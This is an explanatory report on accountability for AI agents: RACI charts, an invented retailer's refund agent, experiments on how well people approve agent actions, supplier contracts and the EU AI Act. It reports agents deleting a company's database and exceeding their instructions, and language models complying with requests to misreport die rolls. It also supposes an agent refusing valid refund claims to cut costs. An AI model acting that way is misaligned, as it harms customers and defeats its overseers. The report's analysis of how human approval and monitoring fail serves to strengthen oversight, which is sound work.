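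Software can help enforce an owner's authority. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital authorisation that lists the employee records the agent may use and the maximum total it may transfer. Secure hardware blocks any action outside those limits. The agent cannot pay anyone until the director authorises the run, which gives the director more control than being named as the owner in a policy document.

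More people than an agent's owner should be able to stop it. The chart in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) makes one role accountable for an emergency stop but also gives the task of triggering it to an auditor and the chief information security officer. An unnecessary stop usually just delays work, while a late one may do much more harm, so it makes sense to let several people stop an agent without asking one another.

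Repair needs its own row because it often requires different skills. Cranefield and Oren list four remedies from research on public services: correcting the error, compensating the people it harmed, penalising those responsible, and making sure the error does not happen again. The person responsible for repair needs the power to correct errors and compensate people quickly. A customer whose refund was too small wants the missing money, and possibly compensation for a resulting bank charge, long before the company has decided whether anyone was at fault.

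### Whether an agent can be marked Responsible

McDaniel argues that an agent can be Responsible because it can do the work, but the Accountable party must remain human "for now". He cites a 13-hour outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in December 2025. The *Financial Times* attributed it to Kiro, an AI coding agent, while AWS blamed the human supervisors who had let Kiro's code into production. McDaniel considers Kiro responsible for the coding error and the supervisors accountable.

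But saying that Kiro was responsible for the error means that Kiro caused it, whereas an R on a chart assigns a task in advance. McDaniel's stronger argument is that companies will struggle to redesign work sensibly if they don't admit that software now does some of it. Leaving agents off the chart can also be unfair. If the chart lists a clerk as Responsible for thousands of payments that an agent made, the clerk seems to have made payments they never saw, and could become a moral crumple zone.

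In *AI Agents in Your RACI*, an article for the software company Profit.co, Gerald argues against giving agents RACI roles. He says that RACI cells have always been meant for people, and that an agent has neither authority nor ownership of the result. A cell with an agent's name looks as complete as one with a person's name, so nobody notices that the work has no owner. Gerald then weakens this position by allowing agents to be Responsible if a named person reviews their output before it has consequences. Profit.co sells software with such reviews built in. Under his condition, agents could not be Responsible for a large and useful group of actions, such as small refunds, that companies let them complete without approval.

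*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* goes further than McDaniel by making a software component both Responsible and Accountable for detecting deadlocks, in which agents wait for one another indefinitely. Software is probably the right choice for this, since a person could not watch so many exchanges. But the paper's chart lists every other role in that row as only Consulted or Informed, so if the software misses a deadlock, it is unclear who has to find out why.

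There is a little evidence about what happens when people work beside an agent with an uncertain role. Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026), in *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, studied an agent that joined the group chats and shared documents of more than 20 teams at a large technology company over five months. It could schedule meetings, report software bugs and message people without being asked. In June and July 2026, the researchers interviewed 17 employees from 11 of the teams, chosen for a mixture of good and bad opinions of the agent, and looked for themes in their answers.

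One participant described a "bystander effect". When someone asked for help in a chat and the agent replied, colleagues assumed the problem was being handled and said nothing, even though the agent was not helping. Another compared the agent to an intern with nine people telling it what to do. The agent also tagged a vice-president in 16 bug reports, apparently mistaking a senior member of the group for someone who fixes bugs. Qadri and colleagues conclude that organisations need clear chains of governance showing who is responsible for an agent's actions.

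The bystander effect would follow from Gerald's argument, but the evidence for it is one person's account. All 17 participants worked for the same company, 11 were software engineers, and four had used the agent for only a week. The agent's developers co-wrote the paper, although separate researchers recruited the participants and analysed the interviews. The study can show that this confusion occurs, but not how common it is or whether a better chart would prevent it.

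Labels may also affect how carefully people check work. Ferrazzi and Smith (2026), in *Your AI agent can be a teammate*, report research by Emma Wiles of Boston University in which people caught 18% fewer errors when told the work came from an "AI employee" rather than a chatbot. Listing an agent by name among the staff might have a similar effect, though Wiles's finding is not a direct test of this.

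Giving the chart a separate column for the agent's part in each action resolves much of the dispute. The R can then go to the people who do the work around the action, such as checking samples or approving exceptions. This keeps both McDaniel's accurate description of who does what and Gerald's requirement that every letter refer to a person. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* similarly records an agent as an "executor" while people accept the risk.

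### What an agent would need to hold a duty

Something can do a job without having a duty to do it. A thermostat, for example, keeps a room warm but has no duty to do so. AI agents are far more capable than thermostats, which raises the question of what else they would need before they could have duties.

Christian List gives three conditions for being an agent in a minimal sense. The system must represent how things are, have goals, and be able to act on both. Altehenger and Menges (2024), in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, assume that many AI systems already meet these conditions. But they point out that toddlers and many animals do too, and it remains an open question whether anyone should blame a toddler. Meeting the conditions also doesn't show that an agent can be trusted with duties, since toddlers meet them and no parent would leave a toddler in charge of a baby.

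Altehenger and Menges think there is some reason to blame AI systems, even if the systems do not deserve it. They argue that blame has useful functions, such as changing the future behaviour of whoever receives it. If they are right, it may be worth telling a refund agent that it made a mistake. That would justify correcting the agent, which is different from relying on it to make sure that refunds are right.

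Cranefield and Oren ask what an agent would have to do to take part in accountability. Before a task, it would plan for the possibility that someone might ask for an explanation and decide which records to keep. Afterwards, it would answer questions and change its methods in response. They imagine robots delivering supplies after an earthquake, one of which arrives hours late. A human operator questions it and learns that it had followed a rule against requesting a new aerial survey when its map was less than a day old. The operator shortens the limit to an hour and sends the urgent supplies by drone.

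The robots in this story explain their actions well, but the operator decides on every remedy. Later, several drones break down because the operator had postponed their maintenance without asking a technician. The operator's supervisor discovers this and requires that a technician be consulted in future. Even in a scenario designed to show what accountable machines could contribute, people are responsible for repairing the harm and preventing it from happening again.

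Another difficulty is whether an agent can meaningfully accept responsibility. Cranefield and Oren describe a proposal by Baldoni and colleagues under which a software agent is accountable only for goals that it has explicitly accepted, after stating what resources it needs. Van de Poel and Sand have a similar doubt about imposing responsibility on someone who has not accepted it. A language model will usually agree to a task when asked, but its agreement means little unless it could have refused and the agreement still governs what the agent does after the company changes the agent's instructions or replaces the model.

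The most serious obstacle is that seeing to something includes replacing a process that no longer works. For a refund agent, the failing process may be the agent itself. A good agent might report most of its own errors, but a company would be unwise to let it decide whether to withdraw itself. List has suggested that AI systems could have assets or insurance to pay compensation. That might settle who pays for a harm, but somebody would still have to notice the harm and respond to it.

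This applies even if agents become better than people at the work. An agent may already be better than any employee at spotting unusual refunds. That would be a good reason to give it more work, under a person who can take that work away again.

### An invented example: a retailer's refund agent

In this invented example, a retailer uses an agent to handle 6,000 refund requests a day. The agent decides requests of up to $200 by itself, which make up 90% (5,400 a day), and sends the other 600 to human approvers. The retailer has filled in five rows.

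| Action class | Agent's part | Responsible | Accountable | Consulted | Informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small refunds (up to $200) | Decides and pays | Refund analyst, who checks a daily sample | Head of refunds | Fraud manager | Finance controller |
| Large refunds (over $200) | Prepares the case; cannot pay | Approvers | Head of refunds | Fraud manager, if a case looks suspicious | Finance controller |
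| Changes to instructions | May suggest wording; cannot apply it | Agent engineer | Head of refunds | Fraud manager, approvers | Duty managers, customer service |
| Emergency stop | None; cannot prevent or reverse a stop | Any approver or fraud analyst | Duty manager on shift | Nobody beforehand | Head of refunds and agent engineer, immediately |
| Repair of wrong refunds | Finds similar cases; cannot pay | Customer service staff, payments clerks | Customer service manager | Head of refunds | Affected customers, finance controller |

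The head of refunds is the agent owner. The retailer's working copy would list the names of the job holder and a deputy beside each job title.

Each small refund matters little, but if the agent paid the $200 maximum on all 5,400, it would spend $1.08 million in a day. The retailer therefore needs a daily limit as well as the $200 limit. The payment system should enforce both, because telling the agent not to exceed them would be no stronger than the instructions at PocketOS. The $200 limit should also apply to the total for each order. Otherwise, a customer with a doubtful claim for $600 could avoid the approvers by splitting it into three or more requests.

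Making the head of refunds accountable for both small and large refunds lets one person decide whether $200 is still the right dividing line. The head of refunds should also be accountable for the agent's instructions, even though the agent engineer writes them, because changing a sentence about what counts as "damaged" could alter the outcome of hundreds of refund requests the same day. IMDA suggests a lighter review for minor changes such as refining a prompt. For this agent, the retailer should judge whether a change is minor by testing its effect on past requests, not by the number of words changed.

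The duty manager, rather than the head of refunds, owns the emergency stop because the agent works through the night and the head of refunds does not. Approvers, fraud analysts and the head of refunds can all stop the agent without permission, but the duty manager must make sure that somebody does so when necessary. After a stop, new requests wait in a queue. Only the head of refunds can restart the agent, because someone must first judge that the problem is over.

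The customer service manager is responsible for repair because the head of refunds will be busy with the agent and may be inclined to believe that only a few refunds went wrong. The manager needs a budget and a way to pay customers without using the agent. The agent can search for similar cases, but a person should check the results because the fault that caused the errors might also make the agent miss some of them.

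### How charts fail

The retailer's chart could easily have been worse if it had made both the head of refunds and the head of engineering accountable for the agent's instructions. If complaints rose after a change, the head of refunds might assume a technical fault and wait for engineering, while the head of engineering blamed the refund policy. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* allows two Accountable roles in the same row of a chart as a "dual signature". Requiring two people's consent before a risky change takes effect is reasonable, but one of them should then be accountable for what happens next, and an emergency stop should never need two signatures.

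An owner without authority is harder to spot, because the chart looks correct. Koch and Wellbrock warn that a reviewer without the time, evidence or authority to reject an agent's work is "formally responsible but practically powerless". An owner can be in the same position. If engineers could change the instructions without the consent of the head of refunds, that person would be answering for other people's decisions. The company can test for this by asking each Accountable person to use their powers in an exercise, for example by lowering the $200 limit or rejecting a proposed change. It also needs to check the other conditions for a workable assignment, such as time and skill.

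A single person is a better owner than an AI governance committee, which some companies would choose. If the committee meets monthly, it can't respond to a problem on a Saturday night, and each member may expect another to deal with it. Its chair could be Accountable if the committee's rules allow the chair to act alone between meetings. Naming a department as the owner creates the same problem, and the solution is also to choose one person in it. The committee can still set policy, and its members' expertise makes it a good choice for the Consulted column.

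Companies are most likely to forget the repair row. Suppose a change to the instructions makes the agent leave delivery charges out of small refunds, and nobody notices for three days. Up to 16,200 customers may have received too little. The agent engineer corrects the wording within an hour, new refunds are correct, and the technical team closes its ticket. Without a repair row, nobody is responsible for finding those customers and sending them the rest of their money, and most of them will never notice that it is missing.

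## Checking that the people who oversee an agent can do it

The retailer has named human approvers for 600 large refunds a day, but it doesn't yet know whether they would notice a wrong one. To find out, it has to identify what the job demands and then test how well people do it.

### Four forms of oversight

A person can approve every step an agent takes, approve only the critical steps, watch the agent and interrupt it, or audit its work afterwards.

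Someone who approves every step has to understand each proposed action and stay alert through a long run of harmless ones. They also have to be available whenever the agent needs approval, which uses up much of the time the agent was meant to save. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) warns that people click "approve" by reflex when they are prompted too often, but that an agent can do irreversible damage if it prompts them too rarely. It proposes that software block forbidden actions and allow low-risk ones, so that a person decides only the rest.

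If people approve only the critical steps, somebody has to decide in advance which steps are critical. IMDA suggests requiring approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. The approver then gets fewer but harder cases, and may not know what the agent did beforehand. IMDA also recommends refusing an action by default when no approver can be reached.

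Watching demands more continuous attention. *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) divides watching into noticing what the agent is doing, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next. Prediction is especially hard because an agent can change its plan halfway through. The paper argues, on theoretical rather than experimental grounds, that a person can seem to share an agent's understanding of a task while having lost real oversight of it. Watching also fails if the agent acts too fast, as it did at PocketOS.

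Programmers seem to shift from approving an agent's steps to watching it work as they gain experience. New users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, let it run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve fewer steps but interrupt the agent more often, though The Decoder describes that increase as small.

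An auditor has more time than an approver but can't prevent anything, so auditing suits actions that the company can reverse. The auditor needs good records and has to know what the right result would have been. Small samples often miss rare errors. If the retailer's refund analyst checks 100 of the 5,400 small refunds each day, the day's sample will almost certainly include a fault that affects 3% of them, but it will miss a fault that affects one in a thousand about nine times out of ten.

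### Experiments on people reviewing agents

An agent's request for permission can look harmless because the problem lies in an earlier step. Suppose a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file, then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, but sending the file would break the user's instruction.

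In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested what helps people catch such cases. They divided 80 volunteers equally among four approval screens and gave each person 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
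| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The consequence summary may have helped further, but after statistical adjustment its effect could plausibly have ranged from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. Even with the best screen, reviewers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. When a breach depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with the summary and the same number with the log.

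These results support only part of IMDA's advice to keep approval requests short and avoid long logs. The shortest prompt was the quickest to read but by far the least safe. Someone approving a large refund needs to see the customer's claim, the relevant policy and the order's history, preferably with a sentence explaining what the payment would do.

Other overseers may know little about software. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 Americans from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant for a day. Seven of the 18 actions the assistant proposed, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had requested.

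People who had to approve every action approved 40% of the seven excessive ones, spending about eight seconds on each decision. A second group saw only the ten actions that an automated check had escalated, including all seven excessive ones, and approved 46% of the excessive ones. A third group wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They received about 11 prompts each, but 60% of the excessive actions went ahead. They had chosen "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant asked, they usually agreed.

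Not every excessive action in this study was harmful. Most people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, and they may have been glad of the help. But about a third of the group approving every action also let it permanently delete an old work timesheet. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, so an organisation should not rely on asking approvers whether they are in control.

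The largest test is in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research company hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

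Anthropic used this result to justify replacing most approval prompts with the automated check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, so they had less reason to be careful than engineers protecting their own database. Still, the decline over a session fits what Bainbridge and the NTSB reported about monitoring reliable machines.

Evidence about reviewing AI-written code is less direct. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a finding by Ji and colleagues that developers trust such code too much, skip careful review and rate it as more secure than human-written code despite evidence to the contrary. This suggests that a company should not count a developer's approval of an agent's code as a security check unless it has tested which flaws the developer catches.

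### Whether accountability makes people more careful

Organisations often respond to poor checking by telling people they will be held accountable for mistakes. Older experiments on automation bias suggest that this helps in some circumstances.

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, the psychologist Linda Skitka measured how often people overlook or follow a computer's mistakes. She had 80 students perform simulated flight tasks, half of them with a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid failed to announce six events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, even though they knew their other instruments were always accurate.

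The students followed the aid's mistakes even though they thought it was only about 82% reliable, below its actual 94%. Warning approvers that an agent can be wrong is therefore unlikely to be enough. But removing the aid would have been a poor remedy, because it raised students' overall scores from about 84 to 89 out of 100.

In a study published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer of both kinds of error when held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. This result is a reason to hold approvers accountable for whether their decisions are right rather than for how fast they clear the queue.

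The results were less encouraging for professional pilots. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that holding pilots accountable in a simulator made no significant difference. A later analysis showed that pilots who felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but it is unclear whether feeling accountable made them careful or careful pilots were more likely to feel accountable. In a smaller experiment, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in simulated combat with an aid that was either 60% or 80% reliable. The less reliable aid led to more mistakes, but not among students who were held accountable.

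Pilots already have strong professional reasons to be careful, which may be why adding a formal demand for accountability changed little. Many office approvers are probably more like the students. Accountability could make them more attentive, but it can't give them more time or information that isn't on the screen.

### How instructions can weaken honesty

An approver who checks cases well will still do harm if the person who instructs the agent wants a dishonest result. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, using a game in which people privately saw a die roll and received more money for reporting a higher number. In the first experiment, 597 participants either reported ten rolls themselves or delegated the reports to a machine, and the method of instructing the machine varied between groups.

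| How people reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximise accuracy" and "maximise profit" | About 15% |

A second experiment let 801 people choose whether to delegate, and the results among those who did were very similar. Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by how morally uncomfortable each way of instructing the machine is. People who write "report a six when the die shows a one" have to recognise that they are ordering a lie, but if they only turn a dial towards profit, they can leave the method to the machine.

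Participants who wrote instructions in ordinary language did not ask machines to cheat noticeably more than they asked people to. Many human agents refused requests for full cheating, even though they were paid to comply, whereas GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time. The most effective safeguard was an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, added to the end of the user's instructions. These models are old, so the percentages may not apply to current agents, but the finding about people who set goals does not depend on the model they use.

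A head of refunds could create the same problem by telling the agent to "keep refund costs down". The agent might start refusing valid claims even though nobody asked it to, and approvers might accept the refusals if they had adopted the same goal. The retailer should write explicit rules for when a customer is owed money, and someone who does not benefit from lower refund costs should read the agent's instructions before they take effect.

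### The approvers' workload

Before blaming approvers for hasty decisions, the retailer should check how much time they have. If it employs two, each working seven hours a day, they have 84 seconds for each of the 600 cases, assuming they take no breaks in those hours and never stop to ask a question. If one is ill, the other has 42 seconds per case.

Suppose an approver needs four minutes to check a case properly, which means reading the customer's messages, looking at the photographs and comparing the claim with the policy. All 600 cases would take 40 hours, so the retailer would need six approvers. With only two, it could send them no more than 210 cases a day.

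If 2% of the cases, or 12 a day, are wrong, two hurried approvers who catch 50% of them would let six through each day, while six careful approvers who catch 90% would let through an average of 1.2. The four extra approvers would therefore stop 4.8 more mistakes a day. If each mistake costs $300, they would save $1,440 a day, or $360 each. That might barely cover the cost of employing them, so a retailer would reasonably look for a cheaper solution.

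Having approvers check only 210 cases is cheaper, but the agent then pays the other 390 without approval. If the retailer chose the 210 at random, they would include only about four of the 12 wrong cases. Even if careful approvers caught all four, about eight mistakes would get through, which is worse than hurried checks on everything. Checking fewer cases is an improvement only if the retailer can choose ones likely to be wrong, so that the 210 include at least seven of the 12. It might select unusually large claims, customers with many recent refunds, or cases where the policy is ambiguous.

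This comparison assumes that hurried approvers catch half the mistakes. If they caught only 13.6%, like Anthropic's testers, about ten mistakes a day would get through, and careful checks on a random 210 would be better. The retailer can't choose sensibly without knowing its approvers' actual catch rate.

### What Singapore's checks can miss

IMDA added several checks on human oversight to version 1.5 of its framework. It recommends that organisations audit approvals, track how often people reject or change an agent's actions, measure how quickly they respond, and look for reviewers whose decisions differ markedly from everyone else's. These checks help organisations decide where to look, but each can either raise a false alarm or miss a problem.

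| Check | Possible warning sign | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Few rejections may mean that people approve everything | A good agent also gives people little to reject |
| Response time | Quick decisions may mean fatigue or too much trust | Easy cases are quick, and a slow approver may be doing something else |
| Unusual reviewers | A different pattern may mean poor judgement | The unusual reviewer may be the only careful one, or may get the hardest cases |
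| Audits of approvals | Wrong approvals show what people missed | Auditors may share the approvers' assumptions, and small samples miss rare errors |

Override rates are the easiest measure to misread. At the retailer, 2% of the cases are wrong, so a perfect approver would reject 2%. An approver who rejected 12 cases a day at random would have the same rate but would stop a wrong refund only about once every four days. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The high approval rate is a good reason to suspect careless approval, but only the planted commands showed how much people missed.

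Taking longer also doesn't guarantee a better decision. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people who saw the full log took longer than those who saw the consequence summary, but approved more unsafe requests. If a company set a minimum time for each decision, approvers might just wait before clicking, without checking the request more carefully.

An audit of approvals comes closer to measuring whether approvers catch mistakes, if the auditor rechecks each case without seeing the approver's reasons. But if approvers miss six wrong refunds a day, only about 1% of the refunds they approve are wrong. An auditor who samples 50 of those approvals will find no mistakes about 60% of the time, and the retailer might wrongly conclude that its approvers are excellent.

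IMDA also recommends training reviewers to recognise common failures and making sure they have enough expertise. In one of its case studies, the recruitment software company X0PA trains users to expect its agents to misjudge candidates with unusual careers. Approvers with this training know what to look for, but their employer still needs evidence that they catch these mistakes.

### Planted test cases

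A more direct method is to put cases with known errors among the real ones and count how many the approvers catch. The retailer might plant a refund for an order that it has already refunded, or a refund supported by a photograph of a different product. Because the retailer knows these refunds should be rejected, it can tell whether an approver who rarely rejects anything is careless or is overseeing a good agent.

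If the retailer plants five cases a day and each takes four minutes to check, they use 20 minutes of the two approvers' combined 14 hours. After 20 working days, the retailer has 100 results. If the approvers catch 70 of the 100, their true catch rate is probably between about 61% and 79%. If they caught the same share of only 20 cases, the range would be about 50% to 90%, which is too wide to tell a good approver from a mediocre one. The retailer should therefore use the results to judge the approval process before comparing individuals.

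Someone also has to write realistic cases and keep them up to date, or approvers will learn to recognise them. If planted errors are much more common than real ones, approvers may become more alert than usual, which would make the measured catch rate too high. The retailer has to make sure a planted refund can never be paid, even if an approver accepts it. In Anthropic's test, only the text of the prompt changed, so approving the dangerous command did not run it.

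Staff may resent hidden tests, particularly if managers use them to find people to punish. The retailer should tell approvers that some cases are planted, without saying which, and show each approver the ones they missed. It should also plant some unusual refunds that are correct. Otherwise, an approver could get a perfect score by rejecting every unusual refund, including those owed to honest customers.

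After a low score, the retailer needs to look at which errors approvers missed to work out what to change. If they miss duplicate refunds, the screen may not show earlier payments, and a simple automatic check would catch duplicates better than a person would. If they miss more errors late in the day, they may need shorter shifts or fewer cases. Retraining approvers would probably achieve little while they have only 84 seconds per case.

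### Whether human approval at scale is only nominal

Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* argues that high approval rates show that the human in the loop is not working as intended. The experiments largely support this for long runs of routine prompts. Anthropic's results are particularly discouraging because human testers caught only six dangerous commands that the automated check had allowed. Using both would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

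The opposing view is that people can oversee agents well if organisations ask them less often and about the right things. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. People evidently read plans more critically, although they may reject many of them because they prefer a different approach rather than because they have spotted a danger.

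Fewer prompts did not lead to better decisions in Yan's experiment, where the group that had to approve every action blocked more excessive actions than any other group. But participants faced at most 18 prompts, probably too few to cause serious fatigue. Anthropic's testers got worse as prompts accumulated, but they caught only 17% even at the start. Asking for fewer approvals may preserve people's attention, but they also need a decision they can understand and enough information to make it.

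People are most useful when they have information that the software lacks. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the automated check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up" some work as permission to overwrite the work's history. If the prompt is clear, the user can say immediately whether they consented. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

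For the retailer, this favours automatic limits and checks for duplicate payments, with approvers deciding the cases that need judgement, such as whether a stain in a photograph was there when the dress arrived. Approvers would have four minutes for each case and would see why the software had sent it to them. The retailer should plant errors among the cases that people review and also among those that the software approves by itself, since approvers will never see mistakes in the latter.

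## Dividing duties between the deployer and its suppliers

The retailer can plant test cases and hire more approvers on its own, but it cannot retrain the model that judges whether a dress is damaged, or recover a record that its payment company has deleted. It depends on suppliers for these, and can make demands of them only through contracts and the law.

### What each party can see, change and restore

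IMDA's framework divides an agent's supply chain into model developers, platform providers, tool providers, companies that build agents, deployers and end users. One company can have several of these roles. Railway, for example, both hosted PocketOS's database and supplied the API that the agent used to delete it.

The table lists what each party is usually the only one, or much the best placed, to do.

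| Party | Can see | Can change | Can restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How the model behaves across many customers | The model's training and default behaviour | An earlier version of the model |
| Agent provider | The instructions and steps its product adds to a request | Which tools the model gets and when the agent asks for confirmation | Earlier settings and instructions |
| Platform | Activity on its servers | Protections for every account, such as a delay before deletion | Data from its own backups |
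| Tool provider | The requests its service receives | Which requests its service accepts | Records inside its service, such as a cancelled booking |
| Deployer | What the work is for and whom it affects | The agent's access, limits and approvers | Its customers' affairs, for instance by correcting a refund |
| End user | What they meant by a request | The request itself | Often nothing, though they can report the error |

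Because deployers don't control most of the items in the table, IMDA advises them to ask suppliers for access keys with narrow permissions, a separate identity for each agent and logs of what the agent did. If a supplier cannot provide these, the deployer should find another supplier, build its own agent or give the agent less to do.

### Shared responsibility in the cloud

Cloud providers have long divided security duties with their customers under a "shared responsibility model". The provider secures the cloud itself, including the buildings and machines, and the customer secures what it puts there. The provider is therefore responsible if a thief carries a disk out of a data centre, while the customer is responsible if it publishes its payroll file by mistake. SiliconANGLE's *Beyond shared responsibility* (2026) notes that many early customers misunderstood even this simple division and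 assumed the provider was protecting their data.

The division works because most failures belong to one layer, but an agent's mistakes often involve several. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, imagines a user who asks an agent to resolve a complaint and expects a draft reply. The deployer has connected the agent to customer records and outgoing email, and the developer has set it to send messages without confirmation. The agent could then email private information to a stranger even though every layer worked as its owner intended.

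The risk depends on both how the agent behaves, which the provider shapes, and what it can reach, which the deployer decides. Suppose an agent takes a destructive step that nobody requested once in every 10,000 tasks, and destroys $1 million of data each time. The expected loss is $100 per task. If the provider makes such steps ten times rarer, the loss falls to $10. If the deployer instead restricts the agent to data worth $1,000, it falls to 10 cents. But the provider may not know what the data is worth, and the deployer may not know how often the agent takes such steps. If an update makes them twice as common, the deployer's expected loss doubles even though the deployer has changed nothing.

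SiliconANGLE's analysts propose that companies agree on who can do what, who can stop the agent, who can prove what happened and who pays. Deployers should also settle who repairs any damage the agent causes, since compensation for a lost database does not restore the records.

### Contract terms that create duties in advance

A contract can assign each supplier duties based on what it is able to do, before anything goes wrong. For agents, the five most important terms cover changes to the model, logs, help during an incident, restoration and interim costs.

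**Notice of changes.** *Agentic AI*, a guide by the Australian law firm Mallesons, warns that an agent may suddenly behave differently when a supplier changes its model or tools, and that some leading models are retired after only a year or two. Anthropic's published policy in 2025 gave customers at least 60 days' notice before it retired a publicly released model. That would give the retailer time to test the replacement on past refund requests. But an agent provider can also rewrite the agent's instructions or switch models while the old model is still available. The contract should require notice of these changes too and let the deployer keep the old version while it tests the new one. Urgent security fixes need an exception, but the provider should still notify the deployer when it installs them.

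**Access to logs.** After a wrong payment, the agent provider may hold the record of the agent's steps while the payment company holds the record of the transfer. The retailer needs both, with a shared reference number to match them. Its contract with each supplier should specify which records the supplier keeps, for how long, and how quickly it will hand them over. Thirty days is too short if a customer first notices an error in a quarterly statement. Suppliers have good reasons to withhold other customers' data and some product details, but they can still provide a list of the agent's commands and the results.

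During an incident, a deployer needs more than a general support address. PocketOS waited more than 30 hours without learning whether Railway could recover its data. A useful contract term would require a response within, say, an hour, at any time of day, from someone with the authority to start a restoration. It should also require the supplier to warn the deployer about faults found elsewhere, because a model developer may see the same error at ten companies before any of them recognises a pattern.

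**Restoration.** The contract should state how much recent work the deployer could lose (the recovery point objective) and how long recovery may take (the recovery time objective). PocketOS would have been far better off with a host that made a backup every six hours and promised to restore it within four than it was with its own three-month-old copy. Railway eventually recovered the data, but it had not promised to, so PocketOS could not have planned on it.

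Someone has to pay the engineers before the companies agree on fault. The simplest arrangement is for each company to pay its own staff during the emergency, record its costs and settle the final division later. If a repair needs a large outside payment, the contract can split that payment provisionally. The contract should also state that neither restoring data nor advancing money is an admission of fault.

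Suppliers promise much less than this in their standard terms. In 2025 the business terms of Anthropic and OpenAI generally limited each company's liability to the fees a customer had paid over the previous 12 months. Amazon's standard cloud agreement made customers responsible for backing up their own content. If the retailer pays its agent provider $5,000 a month, a cap of 12 months' fees would be $60,000. That is less than 6% of the $1.08 million the agent could pay out in a day without a spending limit, so the spending limit is worth more to the retailer than the right to sue.

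Large customers can sometimes negotiate better terms, but a company the size of PocketOS usually has to accept what it is offered. It can still keep its own backup that the agent can't reach, and refuse to give the agent any access whose misuse would do more damage than the company could bear.

### The law in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act contains the most detailed statutory duties for deployers, but the main ones do not apply yet. They cover "high-risk" systems, such as those used to screen job applicants or assess people's credit, which would exclude most coding and refund agents. But a company that adapts a general-purpose agent to screen applicants may take on a provider's heavier duties as well as a deployer's.

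Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Deployers must also monitor the system and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. These duties cover much of what was missing in the Uber and Knight accidents, but Article 26 does not say how much time an overseer must have. A separate article requires the provider to build in a way to stop the system safely.

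These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* identifies it as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), the high-risk duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Deployers must already take measures to support "AI literacy" among the staff who operate their systems, so a retailer in the EU should be teaching its approvers about the refund agent now.

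Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them. Such incidents include deaths, serious damage to property and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for the gravest disruption of infrastructure. Under Article 26, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider and the authorities.

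The starting date of Article 73 is less clear. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Article 26 is in those sections, but Article 73 is in a later chapter. But Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for deciding which systems count as high-risk are among those delayed, so the article will probably have little practical effect before December 2027.

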